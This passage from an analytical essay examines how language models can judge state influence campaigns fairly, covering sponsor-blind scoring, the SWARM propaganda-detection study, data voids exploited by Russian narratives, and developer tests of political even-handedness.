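Removing a party's name doesn't help much if the rest of the text reveals who it is, as praise for the Russian army might. Deleting such passages would hide the party better but would also delete the content the model is supposed to judge.

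Some criteria also require facts about the sponsor. If the rubric treats deception by a state resisting an invasion as less serious, the model has to know whether the sponsor is resisting one. The analyst can supply that fact without the name, but a description like "a government resisting an invasion by its larger neighbour" makes the sponsor easy to guess. It is safer to have the model score deception first and apply such criteria only after it is told who the sponsor is.

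The question of who ran a campaign cannot be answered fully blind, and a suspect's record can be legitimate evidence. But a model can still make part of the judgement blind. For example, it can assess how strongly a shared server and a shared advertising account connect two websites before it learns who owns the older one. The analyst then reveals the owner and adds the prior, based on the owner's record, as a separate number, which guards against counting the owner's identity twice.

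### Running one case under several labels

Instead of hiding the name, an analyst can try several names and average the scores:

average score = (1/k) × Σ J(x, label)

Here k is the number of labels, and J is again the model's score. Two campaigns that differ only in their sponsor will get the same average if the analyst uses the same list of labels for both.

The choice of which labels to average over still matters if there is a cut-off. Suppose a model scores a campaign 4 when it is labelled Chinese, Russian or Iranian and 3 when it is labelled American, French or British. Averaging over the Chinese, Russian, Iranian and American labels gives 3.75, while averaging over the Chinese, American, French and British labels gives 3.25. A platform that removes everything above 3.5 would remove the campaign only if it used the first list.

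Averaging also discards relevant differences between parties. A model might reasonably rate a police threat against a Chinese exile's parents 5 for severity if it came from Beijing and 1 if it came from Washington. The average of 3 understates the danger from Beijing and overstates the danger from Washington. A routine network of fake accounts could score 3 under both labels and end up with the same average.

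The gap between labels is therefore worth reporting alongside the average, or instead of it. A large gap shows that the name affected the score, and a person can then decide whether it should have. In the invented test of 200 campaigns described earlier, 34 verdicts changed with the label, so a reviewer would read 34 files instead of 200. The method takes more model calls, because running each of four labels five times requires 20 calls per case.

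UZH also suggests checking the results with a second model. This can catch one model's peculiarities, but not a bias that both share. All four models in Germani and Spitale's experiment agreed less with statements by Chinese authors, so checking any one of them against another could have missed that bias.

### Labels that judge the text

Developers can also change the examples they use to train and test a model. Labelling every article from a notorious outlet "propaganda" and every article from a respected one "not propaganda" produces a large set of examples quickly. But a model trained on these labels can learn to judge articles by their outlet's reputation, and it will score well on any test labelled the same way.

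*SWARM* shows how much this shortcut misses. The researchers turned each of 20 themes from Russian state media into a yes-or-no question, such as whether sanctions on Russia mainly harm the EU. They searched for the themes in nine languages on Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo, and kept 2,183 documents. Two people labelled each document, and a third settled disagreements. The labellers were told to "judge the content, not the source", and to count a document only if it clearly endorsed the narrative. They counted 388 documents, or 18%.

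The researchers then tested a blocklist of known Russian propaganda sites. It caught 35% of the supporting documents (its recall), and 43% of the documents it flagged really were supportive (its precision). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.43 × 0.35 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 0.39

Of the 251 supporting documents that the blocklist missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions had hurt Europe instead of Russia. The blocklist also flagged documents unfairly, because more than half of those it flagged didn't support the narrative in question.

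Language models that read the text did better, with F1 scores from 0.62 to 0.71. The best, GPT-5.4, reached 0.73 when reading the documents in their original languages. Smaller models often mistook discussion of a narrative for support of it. Three classifiers trained on the human labels scored only about 0.5, probably because they had few positive examples and read only the beginning of each document. *SWARM* therefore gives good evidence for judging and testing on content, but not yet for training on these labels.

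Labelling content takes much more work than listing outlets, and people don't always agree on the labels. Agreement between the labellers was 0.54, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They disagreed on 25% of the documents for the claim that the Russian economy can prosper under sanctions, but on only 5% for the claim that the Ukrainian army has a Nazi ideology. Vague accusations leave more room for a reader's loyalties to affect the judgement, so a rubric should break them into specific claims.

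*SWARM* also covers only one side's narratives. Its questions include whether the United States strives for global dominance and whether European foreign policy has double standards. Many independent critics would answer yes to both, so a document that agrees with them isn't necessarily Russian propaganda, even though it supports a narrative that Russia promotes. A model tested only on this material might learn to flag criticism of the West and ignore equally slanted criticism of Russia or China. The researchers suggest testing whether detectors also work for other states. A fair version would include themes that Washington, Kyiv and Beijing promote and apply the same rule for what counts as support to every theme.

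### When the search results are one-sided

A fair rubric can still produce an unfair verdict if the model fills it in from one side's sources. Suppose the rubric asks whether a campaign's claims are false. For a Ukrainian claim, the model finds ten independent reports, two of which contradict it. For a Russian claim about an obscure village, it finds only Russian state media. If it accepts what it finds, it will mark the Ukrainian claim as disputed and the Russian one as true.

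Researchers call a topic with little reliable coverage a data void. In Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a nonprofit that rates websites' disinformation risk tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such topics. It wrote questions about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover, and analysed 128 answers from each model. Claude repeated the contested or false claim in 70% of answers and Mistral in 71%. They differed in what they did with it:

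| Among answers that repeated the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |

One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to the Global Disinformation Index, it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to the same question ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

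The 70% figures overstate the problem because they include answers that repeated a claim in order to question it. The index was also limited to topics where the models were likely to fail. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a small study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found little evidence that Russia had "groomed" chatbots by flooding the web, and attributed references to Kremlin-linked sites mainly to gaps in credible information. The index tested only Russian claims, so it can't show whether the models accept unverified Ukrainian or American claims as readily.

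The index proposes exclusion lists, which stop a model from retrieving known propaganda sites. In a trial with Claude, a list of 191 sites cut the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to 1. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim was similar, at 10 with the list and 13 without it, and the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. The trial therefore does not show that the list makes answers more accurate.

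The Global Disinformation Index also has a financial interest in this remedy, because it describes its exclusion list as its core output and licenses its data to advertising companies and platforms. Someone without a product to license should repeat the test, although this interest doesn't make the index's measurements wrong, and it did publish the disappointing part of the trial. An exclusion list also has the weakness that *SWARM* found in blocklists, and it could hide the pages that an analyst wants the model to examine.

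Part of the imbalance comes from newspapers' own choices. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind, 2026), a memo for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cites a finding that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their articles. State media usually allow it. The language of the question also affects which sources a chatbot retrieves. In September 2026, Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* (2026), a project that audits chatbots across languages, found Russian state or state-linked media in the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and none of the 98 matching answers in English.

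One-sided material can also reach a model through its training data, and a search filter can't remove what the model has already learned. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, contained articles from RT, the pro-Russian Pravda network and a Chinese-linked operation called Glassbridge.

A simpler safeguard for comparisons between parties is to separate searching from judging. The analyst collects one file of evidence for each case and gives the model the same file under every label. The model has to name the source of each disputed fact and mark the fact "unconfirmed" if only an interested party reports it. Under this rule, the model would treat a Russian ministry's claim about Volnoye and a Ukrainian ministry's claim about the next village alike. More cells will be marked "unknown", which some users will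 find frustrating.

### What developers ask of their models

AI companies publish principles that bear on these judgements, though they mostly wrote them with other tasks in mind. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its model, Claude, to behave. It lists three questions for deciding whether an attempt to gain or use power is legitimate: whether the process is fair, whether the power is subject to checks such as elections and courts, and whether the action is open or relies on concealment. None of the questions mentions a country or party, so a covert network fails the test of openness whether Beijing or Washington pays for it.

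The question about checks on power is harder to apply evenly. A lack of competitive elections counts against a government, but a democracy should also be marked down for a secret programme that its legislature knows nothing about. A model that treated every American campaign as accountable because America holds elections would still be judging campaigns by the country behind them.

Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to favour the company's interests when helping users, and it calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice". Both principles matter when a model assesses campaigns about AI companies and data centres. Businesses building on Claude can turn off its default of giving balanced perspectives on controversial topics, for example for debate practice.

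OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Under the heading "Seek the truth together", OpenAI asks its models to avoid steering users with an agenda and to be objective by default. Users and developers can override many of the Spec's guidelines. A company could therefore build a propaganda detector on either firm's model and instruct it to favour one side, so testers need to examine the finished tool as well as the underlying model.

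Anthropic checks political even-handedness with pairs of prompts. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), it used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might ask for an argument in favour of Democratic healthcare policy, and the other for an argument in favour of Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two answers were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. The scores for even-handedness were:

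| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic regards the top four as similar. The set-ups also differed, which matters because Anthropic found that standard background instructions can make an appreciable difference. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with theirs, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) gave scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

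The test also measured how often models refused and how often they acknowledged opposing views. Llama refused most often, at 9%, and Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, at 46%. A model could score well on even-handedness while rarely mentioning opposing views, as long as it omitted them equally in both answers.

OpenAI's own evaluation in October 2025 found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of the company's previous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). That comparison shows improvement, but not how much bias remains or whether GPT-5 is more even-handed than competitors' models.

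### From domestic parties to rival states

A high score on paired prompts doesn't show that a model judges influence campaigns by one standard, because a model could write equally good essays for Democrats and Republicans and still call only one party's fake accounts propaganda. The essays test the model's effort, which should usually be equal for both parties, whereas assessing two campaigns tests its judgement, and it may be right to find one much more deceptive.

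Fairness between American parties is also weak evidence of fairness between states. Anthropic's test focused on current US politics, and the company says it didn't assess international contexts. It also says it trains the model to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. A model could learn to hide a preference between the two and still keep a view that both share, such as suspicion of Beijing. English training text probably also contains far more of each American party's own arguments than of China's or Russia's.

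Policy Genome found no confirmed language difference in seven models' answers to two questions about US elections, though two questions are too few to establish that models are consistent about America. It did find that Grok 4.6 called Marine Le Pen's party in France pro-Russian when asked in Ukrainian and rejected that description when asked in French. The model acknowledged the party's ties to Russia in both languages but used a narrower meaning of "pro-Russian" in French. Le Pen's party isn't a state, but this small example shows how a verdict can change while the facts stay the same, and how fixing the definition beforehand could prevent that.

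Developers could adapt tests they already run. Anthropic simulates conversations in which someone tries to use Claude for an influence operation. In April 2026, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94% of them and Sonnet 4.6 in 90%. Those figures measure resistance to misuse in general. If Anthropic ran each conversation once with a Chinese client and once with an American one, it could also measure whether Claude is more likely to help one than the other.

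### Who should run the tests

Developers know their models best and can fix what they find, but they also benefit from a good score. In Anthropic's test, one Claude model graded itself, another Claude model and four competitors. Anthropic reduced the risk of bias by publishing the prompts and trying other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time, while people in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time.

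Graders that agree may still share a blind spot, and their disagreements are also informative. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only observed that the issue was complex. Claude's stricter reading seems better, but it also widened the gap between Claude and Llama 4. A developer shouldn't be the only one to decide which reading to use.

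Independent review matters more when a case involves the developer's own interests. OpenAI's president has ties to Build American AI, so the company would be a poor choice to decide alone whether ChatGPT judges that group's videos fairly. OpenAI could still supply data and run the prompts if someone else chose the cases and graded the answers.

Tests backed by governments can also reflect their backers' interests. The Institute of the Estonian Language, which the Financial Times' *Europe’s AI champion Mistral vulnerable to Russian disinformation, study finds* describes as state-backed, tested 60 models for susceptibility to Russian propaganda. The test uses 75 questions about 14 Russian narratives, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* Estonia has good reason to worry about its neighbour, and its experts know the material well. But unless the questions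 also include accurate Russian claims, a model could get top marks by rejecting everything Russia says, even when it is true. The grader may also have favoured related models, since it was a Claude model and other Claude models ranked highest. Experts from Propastop, an Estonian group that tracks disinformation, validated the grader, which eases the concern about favouritism but doesn't address the one-sided choice of narratives.

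Think tanks face similar questions about how they classify outlets. In a study for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), Siskind found "state-aligned" media in 57% of answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan. FDD's own experts decided which outlets counted. They excluded the BBC for its editorial independence and included Qatar's Al Jazeera, the most-cited news outlet. Their reasons for including Al Jazeera, such as its funding and its ties to the ruling family, are relevant. But FDD campaigns on policy towards several of the governments concerned, and a different panel might have classified some outlets differently. Reporting the total with and without the disputed outlets would show how much it depends on these classifications.

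The US government buys AI models and could also be a subject of their verdicts. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, and to write those principles into their contracts. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy, objectivity and an acknowledgement of uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires models not to favour ideological dogmas, and the order's example is diversity, equity and inclusion. The order applies only to the models agencies buy. Neither principle includes a test of whether a model judges rival states' campaigns by the same standard.

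If a neutrality rule's only example comes from one side of politics, readers may suspect that the government will enforce it against that side. Fortune (2025) placed Anthropic's even-handedness work in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* cited a training trait about respecting traditional values as a sign that Anthropic was adapting Claude to current political demands. Anthropic says it has trained models on traits of this kind since early 2024, before that administration took office. This weakens the argument about the trait, but the general worry remains because a company that sells to the government has a commercial reason to avoid verdicts that officials might call ideological. A harsh assessment of a Pentagon influence campaign could be one such verdict.

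Outside review is an obvious way to make a model's judgements more consistent. Anthropic has asked the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Collective Intelligence Project to examine how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. The announcement doesn't specify whether the groups choose their own cases or can publish without the company's approval, both of which matter more to their independence than who pays them.

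Testers with different biases would help when the cases involve rival states. An American and a Chinese university could each write half the cases and agree on the rubric, labels and equivalence margin before running any model. Models from both countries could grade the answers, and people from third countries could settle disagreements. The testers would keep some cases secret so that developers couldn't train on them, publish the rest, and disclose their funding. Such a group would be slow to set up, and Chinese academics may not be free to endorse a finding against their own government. If they aren't, universities in countries that trade with both powers, such as Brazil or Indonesia, could write the cases instead.
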